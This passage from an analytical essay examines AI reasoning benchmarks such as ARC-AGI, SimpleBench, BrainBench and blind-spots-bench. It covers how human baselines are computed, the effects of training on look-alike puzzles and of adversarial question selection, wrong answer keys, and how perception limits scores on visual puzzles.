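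Some independent figures support this account. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the ARC format. The puzzles are simpler than ARC's, and each tests one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". With the grids written out as digits, o3 solved 68.3 percent at a low reasoning setting and 77.1 percent at a medium one. People, who saw coloured pictures, solved 73 percent. Three models without reasoning, including GPT-4o, scored much lower than the reasoning models. Two years earlier, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had concluded from the same benchmark that a large gap remained between people and the best AI systems.

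Another possible explanation is that the newer models were trained on the puzzles, since ConceptARC has been public since 2023. But the non-reasoning models could have been trained on the same puzzles, and they still did badly. This comparison is imperfect because the models also differ in size and training. The two o3 scores are better evidence because they come from the same model, but they only compare less reasoning with more.

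Another rival explanation is that reasoning in words was just one way to solve the puzzles. The best entry in the 2024 ARC competition used test-time training, which adjusts the model's internal weights on each puzzle's worked examples before the model answers. The 2025 winners combined this method with many artificial puzzles. The Foundation groups test-time training with test-time reasoning as ways of adapting to a puzzle on the spot. The broader claim that a model has to adapt in this way has better support than the claim that it has to reason in words.

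The Foundation also points to the success of AI coding tools as a sign that the models gained something general. This is the right sort of evidence to look for, because if ARC scores had risen through practice alone, we wouldn't expect much improvement elsewhere. Fodor (2025) notes in *Line Goes Up?* that when people practise parts of an IQ test, their scores improve but become less predictive of how they do on other tasks. However, AI companies also trained their models heavily on code, and the Foundation says that reasoning models do best in subjects they already know and where a program can check the answers. Coding is one of those subjects, so better coding could also have come from practice.

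### Training on look-alike puzzles

The ARC tests have private tasks, which stop a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on similar puzzles. In a loop the Foundation describes, the developer asks a model to make up new ARC-style puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, and starts again. The loop can produce millions of puzzles, so a new private task is never very different from something the model has practised. The Foundation believes that this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally".

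Test-time reasoning is still part of the explanation, because a model has to be able to solve some of the made-up puzzles before it can learn from its own solutions. But after enough rounds of the loop, the model may hardly need to work anything out when it sees a new puzzle.

Making such puzzles in bulk is feasible. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A2RBench*, do it to build a test, though the same method could produce training data. Starting from 20 hand-picked ARC rules, a language model invents a new rule and writes two programs: f, which applies the rule, and g, which undoes it. A computer then checks that

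g(f(x)) = x

for every input x. One of the rules rearranges a list of n items. It finds the smallest number k from 2 upwards that shares no factor with n, and moves the item at position i to position i × k mod n. With 14 items, k is 3, so the item at position 5 moves to position 1. Another model throws out trivial rules, and a further step varies the inputs to turn each rule into many puzzles.

The check catches faulty code, but it doesn't show that anyone could work out the rule from the examples. It also excludes rules that lose information, such as "delete the smallest object", because no program can undo them. On a sample of the finished puzzles, the best model scored 39.8 percent and people scored 68.5 percent. This fits the idea that models do worse on unfamiliar puzzles, though some of these puzzles use three-dimensional blocks, which may make them harder for other reasons.

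Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) show in *ConceptARC at Scale* how much practice can raise a model's score. Their program makes puzzles by combining a scene, a way of picking out objects and something to do to them, for example "colour the objects inside the yellow rectangle green". They made 1,600 new puzzles, checked each by hand, and corrected the 6.2 percent that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples. Then they trained a small model, with 18 million parameters, on the puzzles' worked examples. It got 17.6 percent of new test grids right after training on three examples per puzzle, and 77.4 percent after training on 24. The best of the eight reasoning models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, has 27 billion parameters and got 63.5 percent right from three examples per puzzle.

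So a model with very little general ability can beat much larger ones if it gets enough practice. This is probably close to the most practice can achieve, because the tiny model trained on the same rules it was tested on, with only the grids changed. A developer who doesn't know the private tasks can only train on similar rules.

Mondorf and colleagues also gave the eight reasoning models the original ConceptARC puzzles. The models averaged 54.4 percent on those and 31.2 percent on the new ones. Some of this difference may come from training on the public puzzles. But the new puzzles also differ in other ways, such as showing a count as coloured stripes drawn over the grid. Without human scores on both sets, we can't tell how much harder the new ones are.

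Fodor argues more broadly that scores on many benchmarks rise because developers fit their models to the tests. In one of his examples, GPT-4 correctly answered 65 percent of public physics questions but only 26 percent of questions newly generated by a program. He also sees the quick saturation of new benchmarks as a sign of this fitting. That argument is weaker, since real improvement would saturate them quickly too.

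### The colour code in Gemini 3's reasoning

Companies publish little about their training data, so there is rarely direct evidence that a particular model was trained on ARC-like data. In their later PotARCin study, Beger and colleagues note that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were reportedly trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. Developers are allowed to train on those tasks, but a model trained on them has already seen ARC problems before it is tested.

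The ARC Prize Foundation found a more indirect clue when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Language models receive ARC tasks as tables of digits from 0 to 9, each of which stands for a colour. The Foundation's prompt didn't mention ARC or the colours, but the model's reasoning named the colours that ARC uses for 3 and 6: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

The model is unlikely to have got both of these colours right by luck. Nothing in the prompt suggested colours, and even if the prompt had said that the digits stood for ARC's ten colours, random guessing would have matched both correctly only once in 90 tries. This is strong evidence that the model had been trained on ARC data and recognised the format.

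The model's knowledge of the colour code is much weaker evidence that training on similar tasks raised its score. ARC-AGI-1 has been public since 2019, and thousands of teams have worked on it, so the model could have learned the colours from ordinary web pages and code. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't help much with finding the rule of a new puzzle. And the evidence is one line from one model, with no comparison between a model that had seen ARC data and one that hadn't.

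Beger and colleagues ran a more controlled test on GPT-5.2. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. They ran the public evaluation sets twice with digits and twice with symbols.

| Test | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The researchers conclude that models have overfitted to the digits, learning habits that work only in that format. The results fit this, but models also encounter far more tables of digits than tables of punctuation marks outside ARC, so the symbols may be harder for them to read. Making the same swap in a grid task that no model had trained on would help separate these explanations. The experiment is preliminary and covers one model. Even if ARC training caused the whole drop, habits tied to the digits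 would explain only part of the model's performance, because it kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score and about two-thirds of its ARC-AGI-2 score after the swap.

### Whether models find the intended rule

A model could also have learned to solve ARC puzzles using unintended rules. To test this, Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule for each ConceptARC puzzle along with the output grid. They compared these rules with ones that people had written in an earlier study. Team members classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or inconsistent with the examples. Four of them separately classified the same 192 rules, and each pair agreed on 84.8 percent of the rules on average.

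In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and a person wrote that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that stands for each colour, and remove the first two. This fits the examples only because of how the digits happen to be assigned to colours, and it gave the wrong output for the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude looked for the least frequent values and took the second smallest, which happened to be right.

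About 27 percent of o3's and Gemini's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19 percent of Claude's and 7 percent of people's. The stated rule matched the model's own grid in more than 90 percent of the cases the team checked, so the rules are probably a fair guide to how the models got their answers, though this match doesn't prove it.

The human figure is uncertain because the team could not classify about 19 percent of the rules that people gave with correct grids. People solved about 54 percent of all puzzles by the intended rule if none of the unclear rules were the intended one, and about 68 percent if all of them were. In the setting where the team checked the rules, o3 got 75.6 percent of the grids right, but at most about 55 percent by the intended rule. People were probably ahead of o3 by this measure, although o3 got more grids right.

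People also couldn't have used the digits, because they saw pictures. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts with a table of numbers. They consider the unintended rules less likely to work when the puzzle changes, but don't call them incorrect. These three models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

Mondorf and colleagues also found signs of partly learned rules by giving each puzzle ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten on 93 percent of puzzles but all ten on only 23 percent. Someone who understood the rule and applied it carefully would solve all ten. A model can miss some because it has the wrong rule or because it makes mistakes applying the right one, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

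The researchers found more favourable evidence when they looked inside a model. They recorded the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read each puzzle's examples. They then measured how often this activity was more alike for two puzzles with the same operation, such as moving or recolouring, than for two with different operations. Chance would give 50 percent, and the highest value was 73.4 percent. It was still 71.6 percent when they compared only puzzles that looked similar. So the model appears to represent something general about what a puzzle requires, not just how it looks. The researchers have not shown that the model uses this information when it answers.

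These results suggest that both ability and practice contributed to progress on ARC-AGI-1. Models that reason do much better than models that don't, and they seem to form some general ideas about the puzzles. But they also rely on features of the format that people would ignore, and practice on similar puzzles can produce large gains.

### From ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, models that had made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1 percent. These low scores do not by themselves prove that the earlier progress came only from training on similar puzzles, which no longer helped once the puzzles changed.

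The fall in scores from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether models had got their earlier results by reasoning or by practice, because both the task and the scoring changed. ARC-AGI-3 has no worked examples, and a model that is very good at finding a rule from examples could still be bad at deciding what to try next. Models also lose points for taking more moves than people do. The fall does show that good results on ARC-AGI-2 did not carry over to this task under these conditions.

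The earlier step from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 is a better comparison because both tests use the same format and colour code. OpenAI's o3 had done well on the first test, but a few months later the best models could solve hardly any of the second, so familiarity with the format was not enough. The new tasks also take people much longer, so the drop in scores reflects both harder puzzles and less familiar ones.

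The Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 with training on similar tasks in mind. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the private games are deliberately unlike the public ones. Practising the public games should therefore help less. A developer could still generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, which the Foundation counts as overfitting and tries to exclude from its official leaderboard. But it tests commercial models through the companies' own interfaces, so it cannot tell from the test what a model was trained on. Such training could also have contributed to the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores since March.

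## How tasks are selected and what the human score means

The gap between people and models depends on the human score as much as on the model's. A human score of 100 percent can mean that the average person solves every task. It can also mean that every member of a panel tried every task and at least one member solved each, or that different people tried different tasks and at least one person solved each.

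Human scores on ARC-AGI-1 depend on who is tested and how their results are combined. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private tasks. Together they solved all of them, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a LessWrong post. The post also cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64 percent on the public evaluation tasks. Ten workers tried each of those tasks, and 99 percent of the tasks were solved by at least one worker. The private tasks seem to be harder than the public ones, so easier tasks can't explain the two testers' higher scores.

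Pooling answers raises a score a lot. Suppose ten people each have a 50 percent chance of solving any one of 100 tasks, and their results are independent. The chance that all ten fail a given task is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. The panel then has a 91 percent chance of solving all 100 tasks, although each member solves about 50 on average.

Models also score higher when only the best of several answers counts. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Blind-Spots-Bench*, asked models each question four times. GPT-5.4 averaged 78.9 percent on the text questions but answered 90.7 percent of them correctly at least once. Comparing a human panel's best answer with a model's average therefore makes the gap look larger than it would if both were averages.

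### Two finishers out of ten on ARC-AGI-3

On ARC-AGI-3, the human score of 100 percent means that every game had human solvers. About ten members of the public tried each game in 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. The ARC Prize Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished all its levels without having seen it before. If a game failed, its developer watched recordings of where players got stuck, revised the game and tested it again.

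ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the 25 public games, which total 145 complete playthroughs in 342 runs, or 42 percent. All 10 people who played r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. On 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the runs but only 15 of the complete ones, and excluding it raises the rate only to 45 percent.

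If a share p of people can finish a game, the chance that at least two out of ten finish it is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹.

| Share of people who can finish the game | Chance that it passes the two-in-ten rule |
|---|---|
| 42% | 96% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 9% |

A game that most people fail will therefore usually pass, and a very hard game sometimes passes by luck. Revising and retesting gives hard games more chances. A game that 10 percent of people can finish has a 60 percent chance of passing at least one of three rounds, even if the revisions make it no easier. Its completion rate will also look too high, because it is accepted only after a lucky round. On average, 23 percent of players finish such a game in the round it passes.

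The 42 percent may understate what people can do, though, because it counts only complete playthroughs, and many players got most of the way. The table gives every player's result for the five games with exactly ten runs. Players finished the game in 56 percent of those runs but completed 71 percent of the levels. Players also had only one attempt at each game, and the pay may have encouraged them to give up early. They got $5 for each game they finished, on top of a fixed fee, so it made sense to drop a hard game and start another. Across all the candidate games, half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within 5.9 minutes, although players had about 20.

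Other choices push the rate up. The Foundation excluded sessions from players who rushed through the games with little effort and did not count attempts of 30 moves or fewer. More importantly, the table covers only the public games. The official model scores come from private games, which the Foundation describes as "significantly more difficult for both humans and AI". The share of people who finish a private game is therefore probably lower than 42 percent.

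### Six human figures for ARC-AGI-2

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in 515 sessions. They kept a task if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within their first two tries. About a third of the tasks had more than one test grid, so a task could pass this stage without anyone having completed it. The researchers say that in the final check, two independent testers completed every task in the evaluation sets.

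At least six human figures for this test are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of the final tasks that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Success rate of each task, averaged over tasks |
| 66% | Share of all attempts at test grids that succeeded, apparently for the final tasks |
| 62% | Share of all attempts at candidate test grids that succeeded, including grids the researchers later dropped |
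| 60% | Average on an ARC Prize web page, which does not make clear which tasks it covers |
| About 53% or lower | Estimated average on the semi-private tasks |

The 75 and 66 percent figures can both be right because they weight the tasks differently. Suppose two people try one task and both solve it, while ten people try another and five solve it. The average of the two tasks' success rates is 75 percent, but only 7 of the 12 attempts, or 58 percent, succeeded.

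The lowest figure, an average success rate of 48 to 53 percent, comes from the LessWrong post. It is only an estimate, based on a chart showing that an average of about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task, out of about nine or ten who tried it. It is still the most relevant of the six figures, because models' leaderboard scores come from the semi-private tasks. The higher averages probably include many easy tasks, since the researchers put tasks that most people solved easily into the public training set.

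When models caught up with people depends on which human score is used. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent, roughly the same as the average tester on the same tasks. But the leaderboard listed a human panel at 100 percent, so a reader would have thought the model was barely halfway to human level.

The post offers two explanations for the low average. Some tasks may have several equally good answers but accept only one, so even a perfect solver would sometimes be marked wrong. The author thinks it more likely that many tasks are tricky. More than 300 candidate tasks were solved by fewer than two people, so the designers often misjudged what people could do, and some equally hard tasks probably passed by chance. Later model scores also suggest that ambiguity is not widespread. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent, which would be difficult if a large share of the tasks had several defensible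 answers, unless the model had learned which answers the designers prefer.

The ARC-AGI-2 testers also had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, so they had the same reason to skip hard ones. We don't know how well they would have done if they had been paid to keep trying.

### SimpleBench's nine people

SimpleBench's 83.7 percent is an ordinary average, so it isn't comparable with the 100 percent reported for the ARC tests. If ten people each had an 83.7 percent chance of answering a question correctly, at least two of them would almost always get it right. SimpleBench's human score would therefore be close to 100 percent under the ARC rule, while the human score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games would be 42 percent if it were calculated as SimpleBench's is. ARC-AGI-3 is probably much harder for people than SimpleBench, although the published figures make it look easier.

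With nine people answering 25 questions each, SimpleBench also has only about one human answer per question. If each person's questions were an independent random draw from the 213, the expected share of questions that nobody answered is

(1 − 25/213)⁹ ≈ 32 percent,

or nearly 70 questions. The human test therefore can't show that people are able to solve each question. Epoch AI's page on SimpleBench calls the baseline provisional.

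*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, lists what a report should say about a human baseline. Most of the list applies to any subject. The report should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them, and anything about the recruitment that could bias the sample. It should also state how much time people had, how much they used, and what resources they could consult. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

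One item on the list applies directly to the 100 percent: a report should justify using a human figure that is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's figure. The ARC tests meet most of the other items, since their designers published the number of participants, the pay, the time limits and some demographic information. But the designers compare a model's own score with a human figure based on whether anyone solved each task, and that comparison needs a justification.

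### The case for solvability as the standard

ARC Prize argues that a task belongs in the test if people can do it, because people are "our only proof point of general intelligence". In his interview with Scientific American, Kamradt contrasted such tasks with the "Ph.D.-plus-plus" problems in other benchmarks. He said he did not need to be told that AI was smarter than him, and that it lacked a person's ability to generalise.

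If two untrained people can solve a game, that is enough for Chollet's argument by elimination, no matter how many others fail, because it shows that the game can be solved without special training. Solvability also fits the Foundation's definition of AGI, which refers to any skill a human can acquire rather than to what the average person manages in 20 minutes.

This is a good argument that the tasks are possible, but it doesn't show that people in general can do them. Kamradt made that stronger claim in the same interview, before ARC-AGI-3 came out, saying that "the average human can do these tasks". The average tester solved about half of the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-2, and most attempts at the public games in ARC-AGI-3 ended before the last level.

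The human score also compares one model with many people. The ARC-AGI-3 testers tried about nine games each, so nobody has shown that a single person could finish all of them. A model that did would have done more than any individual tester is known to have done. That is a reasonable target for AGI as the Foundation defines it, but it is harder than matching a typical person.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the choice of human score for comparison hardly mattered, because every model scored below 1 percent. It matters more for a score like GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 percent, which is well below 100 but might be above what the average tester would get. We can't determine this from the completion rates, because the ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on how many moves the player takes.

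### Keeping questions because models got them wrong

The ARC designers selected tasks mainly by whether people could solve them. Other designers use adversarial selection, which means keeping questions because particular models got them wrong. This can make a model look far worse than it is.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a designer makes a new test from only the 200 it missed. The model's score on this test is 0 percent because of how the designer chose the questions. If the model's errors were random, and it has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, it will score about 80 percent when it tries the 200 questions again. If it always misses the same 200, it will score 0 percent again.

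Mixtures fall in between. If p_i is the model's chance of getting question i right, the expected score on the rerun is

Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / Σ (1 − p_i),

where the sums run over all 1,000 original questions. With 100 questions that the model always misses and 900 on which it has an 89 percent chance, the rerun gives about 44 percent. A rerun is therefore a cheap way to find out how stable the failures are.

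Keeping only tasks that people solve and a model fails can create a gap in scores even when both are equally good. Suppose each person and the model have a 50 percent chance of solving any task, and the designer keeps a task if at least two out of ten people solve it and the model fails it once. About half of the tasks remain. The designer can report that humans solve 100 percent of them and the model 0 percent, although both would score about 50 percent on a fresh attempt.

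### BrainBench

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 short questions in 20 categories, each built around a type of mistake that language models are known to make. Tang took the categories from earlier studies, online collections of AI failures and Tang's own experiments. In one question, a boat needs fixing at a repair dock 100 metres along the shore, and the choice is between walking and sailing there. The answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock. In another, the internet connection is down and the options are to google the problem or call the provider.

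The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3 percent of its answers right, and GPT-4o got 39.7 percent. Because Tang searched for weaknesses, these figures don't estimate how often the models fail at common sense in general.

Tang reran the questions, and the failures were fairly stable across runs. The paper describes ten runs per question, but it reports 300 answers per model, which fits three runs of 100 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking gave 241 right answers. It was right every time on 74 questions, and on the other 26 it got 19 of 78 answers right. Depending on how those 19 are spread across the questions, another run would correct between 17 and 32 percent of its wrong answers, compared with about 80 percent if its errors had been random. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the same calculation gives between 32 and 55 percent, so a larger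 share of its errors were slips it would not consistently repeat.

BrainBench has no formal human baseline, as Tang acknowledges. Its questions are supposed to be easy enough for an average adult to answer within seconds, but nobody has tested this under controlled conditions. On three questions, every model answered incorrectly in every run. Tang interprets these failures as blind spots that all the models share, but the benchmark's own answers to those questions could also be wrong. Testing the questions on people would help distinguish between these explanations.

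Tang also translated the questions into Chinese. The average score fell only from 66.6 to 64.0 percent, which suggests that the failures don't depend on English wording. But a translation keeps the same answer key and selection of questions, so it can't reveal problems with either.

### Blind-spots-bench

Santelmo and colleagues built blind-spots-bench by asking each student in a graduate AI course for five questions that looked easy for people but that leading chatbots failed in October 2025. The roughly 287 questions included requests to draw a picture with an exact number of objects, count things in an image and produce a string of a given length. The researchers removed duplicates, questions that models solved easily and questions that seemed too hard for people, which left 235.

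OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were both available when the students wrote their questions. On the text questions of the finished benchmark, GPT-5 scored 70.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.4 percent. GPT-5 answered 82.4 percent correctly at least once in four tries. So most of the failures that had put questions into the benchmark did not recur reliably in models of the same period. Luck may not be the only reason, since the students may have used other models or settings, and the researchers reworded some questions to make them clearer.

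Newer models scored higher, with GPT-5.5 at 84 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 83.3 percent. Some of that rise is likely to be real, but newer models also have an advantage because nobody chose the questions to defeat them. In the example with 1,000 questions, a second model that is also right 80 percent of the time but makes unrelated errors would score about 80 percent on the 200 questions that the first model missed. It would look far more capable than the first model even though it is no better. Santelmo and colleagues say their benchmark may be biased towards the weaknesses of the two models that the students mainly tried to defeat.

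This objection applies less to failures that many different models share. On 21 questions about counting objects in images, the best model got 57 percent right and many got only 30 to 40 percent, which looks like a real weakness. The size of the gap between models and people is unknown, because blind-spots-bench has no human baseline either, and people also miscount.

### Wrong answer keys

A model can also be marked wrong because the official answer is incorrect or the question makes no sense. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for such faults in samples from fifteen well-known benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. In one faulty maths problem, a farmer has ten stalls in the first sentence and twenty in the second. They would have missed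 any faulty question on which every model gave the official answer, so their counts are minimums.

Faulty questions caused a large share of the apparent model errors on some benchmarks and almost none on others.

| Benchmark | Share of apparent model errors due to faulty questions |
|---|---|
| SingleOp (one-step arithmetic) | 90% |
| SVAMP (school maths) | 77% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 48% |
| Winograd schemas | 10% |
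| Navigate (following directions) | 0% |

The Winograd result is the most relevant to human-easy benchmarks, because most of the models' errors there were genuine. Several leading models of early 2025 misidentified what "it" refers to in a sentence where someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Some models, when asked which of two events came second, named the first more than 85 percent of the time. Cleaning up a benchmark can therefore make real failures easier to see.

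Adversarial selection, which keeps only the questions a model fails, greatly raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key and the model gives the true answer to all 20. These count as failures, so if the model scores 80 percent, they are among the 200 questions the designer keeps, and the share of faulty questions rises from 2 to 10 percent. If the model scores 95 percent, only 50 questions remain and 40 percent of them are faulty. Someone therefore has to check the missed questions more carefully as models improve. Reruns don't help, because a model that reliably gives the true answer is marked wrong every time.

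Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for faults in the pattern of answers instead. They assume that a benchmark measures a single ability θ, and that a model's chance of answering question j correctly depends only on that ability and the question's difficulty z_j:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z_j)).

If so, models with higher total scores should do better on every question, which means that getting any given question right should correlate positively with total score. If the correlation is negative, because weak models get the question right and strong ones get it wrong, an expert should look at that question. The researchers combined this check with similar signals on nine benchmarks, and up to 84 percent of the questions they flagged turned out to be faulty. Removing the faulty questions from GSM8K moved the model DeepSeek-R1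 from third-lowest to second place in the ranking.

The method is less suited to human-easy benchmarks. On BrainBench's nested-negation questions, GPT-4o Mini, one of the two weakest models, scored 73 percent, while the much stronger GPT-5.4 with extended thinking scored 47 percent. Questions with this pattern could have wrong answer keys, or they could be valid questions that trap models that overthink. The method also can't be used on questions that every model misses, such as the three in BrainBench, because a correlation can't be computed without variation.

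Human testing is a better check in these cases. If two people independently reach the official answer to an ARC puzzle, that answer is unlikely to be wrong, so the two-solver rule is fairly strong evidence that the answer key is right, even though it is only weak evidence that a task is easy. SimpleBench's human test may not have shown some questions to any of its nine participants, and it provides no such evidence for those questions.

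### Trick questions that people miss too

Some questions have a correct answer key but still don't separate people from models, because people get them wrong too. BrainBench's question about the boat is based on one in which someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. For Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 10,000 people chose between the two answers on an online platform, and 71.5 percent chose driving, the correct answer.

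About 7 in 10 people correctly chose driving, a better result than 48 of the 53 models achieved. GPT-5 did about as well as the people, getting it right in 7 out of 10 tries. Carelessness can't easily explain the human result, because 57 percent of the participants would have had to pick at random, even if everyone else chose driving. The result also makes it hard to believe Tang's claim that every human immediately gets the rental-car version of this puzzle.

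A low model score on such questions can still reveal a weakness, but people have that weakness too, so we need a human score on the same questions to tell whether there is a gap between people and models. This is also a problem for SimpleBench, where the nine people tested got about one in six questions wrong. Without results by category, we can't tell how many of those errors were on trick questions.

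Epoch AI compares such errors to human cognitive biases, because they usually come from not thinking carefully enough. Its newsletter cites a GSM8K question that both GPT-5.5 Pro and people regularly get wrong. The author suspects that these errors matter little in practice, because a model working on a larger task would probably notice its mistake later. BrainBench results only modestly support the idea that more thinking is enough. Extended thinking raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 3 points and that of GPT-5.4 by 3.3 points, and it made answers worse in some categories. However, a model answering a single question doesn't see the consequences of its answer, such as arriving at the car wash without the car.

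## How the task is shown to the model and how the answer must be given

An ARC puzzle that is easy to solve as a picture can be hard to solve as a list of numbers. In one puzzle, a five-by-five grid has a green shape in the upper left and a small block with one yellow cell in the lower right. The position of the yellow cell determines how far to rotate the green shape. Someone looking at the coloured grid immediately sees the two objects. As text, the same grid begins "[0, 0, 3, 0, 0], [3, 3, 3, 0, 0]", and the reader has to reconstruct the shapes before looking for a rule.

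Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, use this puzzle to argue that ARC-style tests favour human eyesight. They didn't measure how much worse people do with the numbers, but most people probably would do worse, and nobody would conclude that they couldn't reason. Wang and colleagues want the same caution when models fail on pictures.

### Four steps to a correct answer

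They divide solving a puzzle into four steps: seeing the examples, inferring the rule, seeing the test input and applying the rule. If the steps are independent, the chance of a correct answer is

P = s₁ × r₁ × s₂ × r₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the chances of success on the two seeing steps, and r₁ and r₂ on the two reasoning steps.

Suppose a task has two seeing steps and two reasoning steps, and a model must get all four right. If its chance of success is 0.55 on each seeing step and 0.95 on each reasoning step, its score is 0.55² × 0.95², or about 27 percent. Raising the chance on each seeing step to 0.98 would bring the score to 87 percent, while making the reasoning steps perfect would bring it to only 30 percent. But a model with 0.95 on seeing and 0.55 on reasoning would also score 27 percent, so the score alone doesn't show which steps went wrong.

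These numbers are invented, but a seeing step as weak as 0.55 is plausible. Three example pairs contain six grids, and a model that reads each grid correctly 90 percent of the time reads all six correctly only 53 percent of the time.

The steps are probably not independent, because a model that can read the examples can usually read the test grid too. If this were always true, the first model would score 0.55 × 0.95², or about 50 percent, instead of 27 percent. The product is still exact if each number is the chance of success on puzzles where the model completed all the earlier steps.

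### Describing each picture separately

Wang and colleagues ran a two-stage experiment to separate perception from reasoning. In the first stage, a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, described each picture in words. It received only one picture at a time, so it couldn't compare the examples and include the rule in a description. In the second stage, a model used the pictures and their descriptions to solve the puzzle. The researchers compared this with the usual method of giving the model only the pictures.

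The puzzles came from three sets. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids and simpler rules. Bongard-LOGO shows two groups of line drawings, one of which shares a concept that the other lacks, and the task is to say which group a new drawing belongs to. ACRE shows six scenes, each with objects and a board that may or may not light up. The model then has to say whether new combinations of objects would light the board, or that there isn't enough information to tell.

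| Test | Model | Pictures only | Pictures and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

The same model wrote the descriptions and solved the puzzles, so no other model supplied the missing information. The Bongard-LOGO rise could be partly luck, since it appears to be based on only 100 puzzles. The Mini-ARC rise is harder to explain by luck, because the percentages fit a rise from 12 to 30 correct answers out of 149.

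If the researchers scored each ACRE question separately, picking one of the three answers at random would give about 33 percent. In that case, LLaVA-1.5 did no better than guessing, even with its own descriptions.

When the stronger GPT-4o then wrote the ACRE descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 still did the reasoning, the score rose from 34.5 to 82.5 percent, compared with 93 percent for GPT-4o alone. This is the best evidence in the study because it shows that LLaVA-1.5, which had looked incapable of the task, could work out most of the answers once it had good descriptions.

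### Where the errors happened

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning for a sample of puzzles and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. When the models were given only pictures, they traced 39 of 44 failures on Mini-ARC to misreading, and 32 of 38 on each of the other two tests.

Assigning failures to the earliest step makes misreading look more important than it may be. A model that misread a puzzle might have failed to infer the rule anyway, but the failure counts only as a misreading. The counts can be turned into a success rate for each step, among the puzzles that got that far. For the 50 Mini-ARC puzzles in the sample, this gives:

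| Step | Pictures only | Pictures and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the examples | 12 of 50 (24%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Inferring the rule | 8 of 12 (67%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Seeing the test input | 7 of 8 (88%) | 17 of 19 (89%) |
| Applying the rule | 6 of 7 (86%) | 13 of 17 (76%) |

The descriptions more than doubled the success rate for seeing the examples but barely changed the rate for inferring the rule. We would expect this if they helped with seeing and not with reasoning, though the later rows contain very few puzzles.

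The same table also counts against the claim that perception explains most of the gap. Perception was GPT-4o's largest single problem, but the model also had a serious weakness in reasoning. If it had read every grid correctly, with the same success rates on the two reasoning steps, it would have solved 0.68 × 0.76, or about 52 percent, of the puzzles. Even that may be too high, since the puzzles it read correctly were probably easier than average.

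On Bongard-LOGO, failures to infer the rule rose from 5 to 12 when the model was given descriptions of the drawings. Wang and colleagues explain that the model had previously misread the drawings in some of these puzzles and now failed at the later step of inferring the rule. Correcting perception errors can therefore reveal reasoning failures.

### What the descriptions may have added

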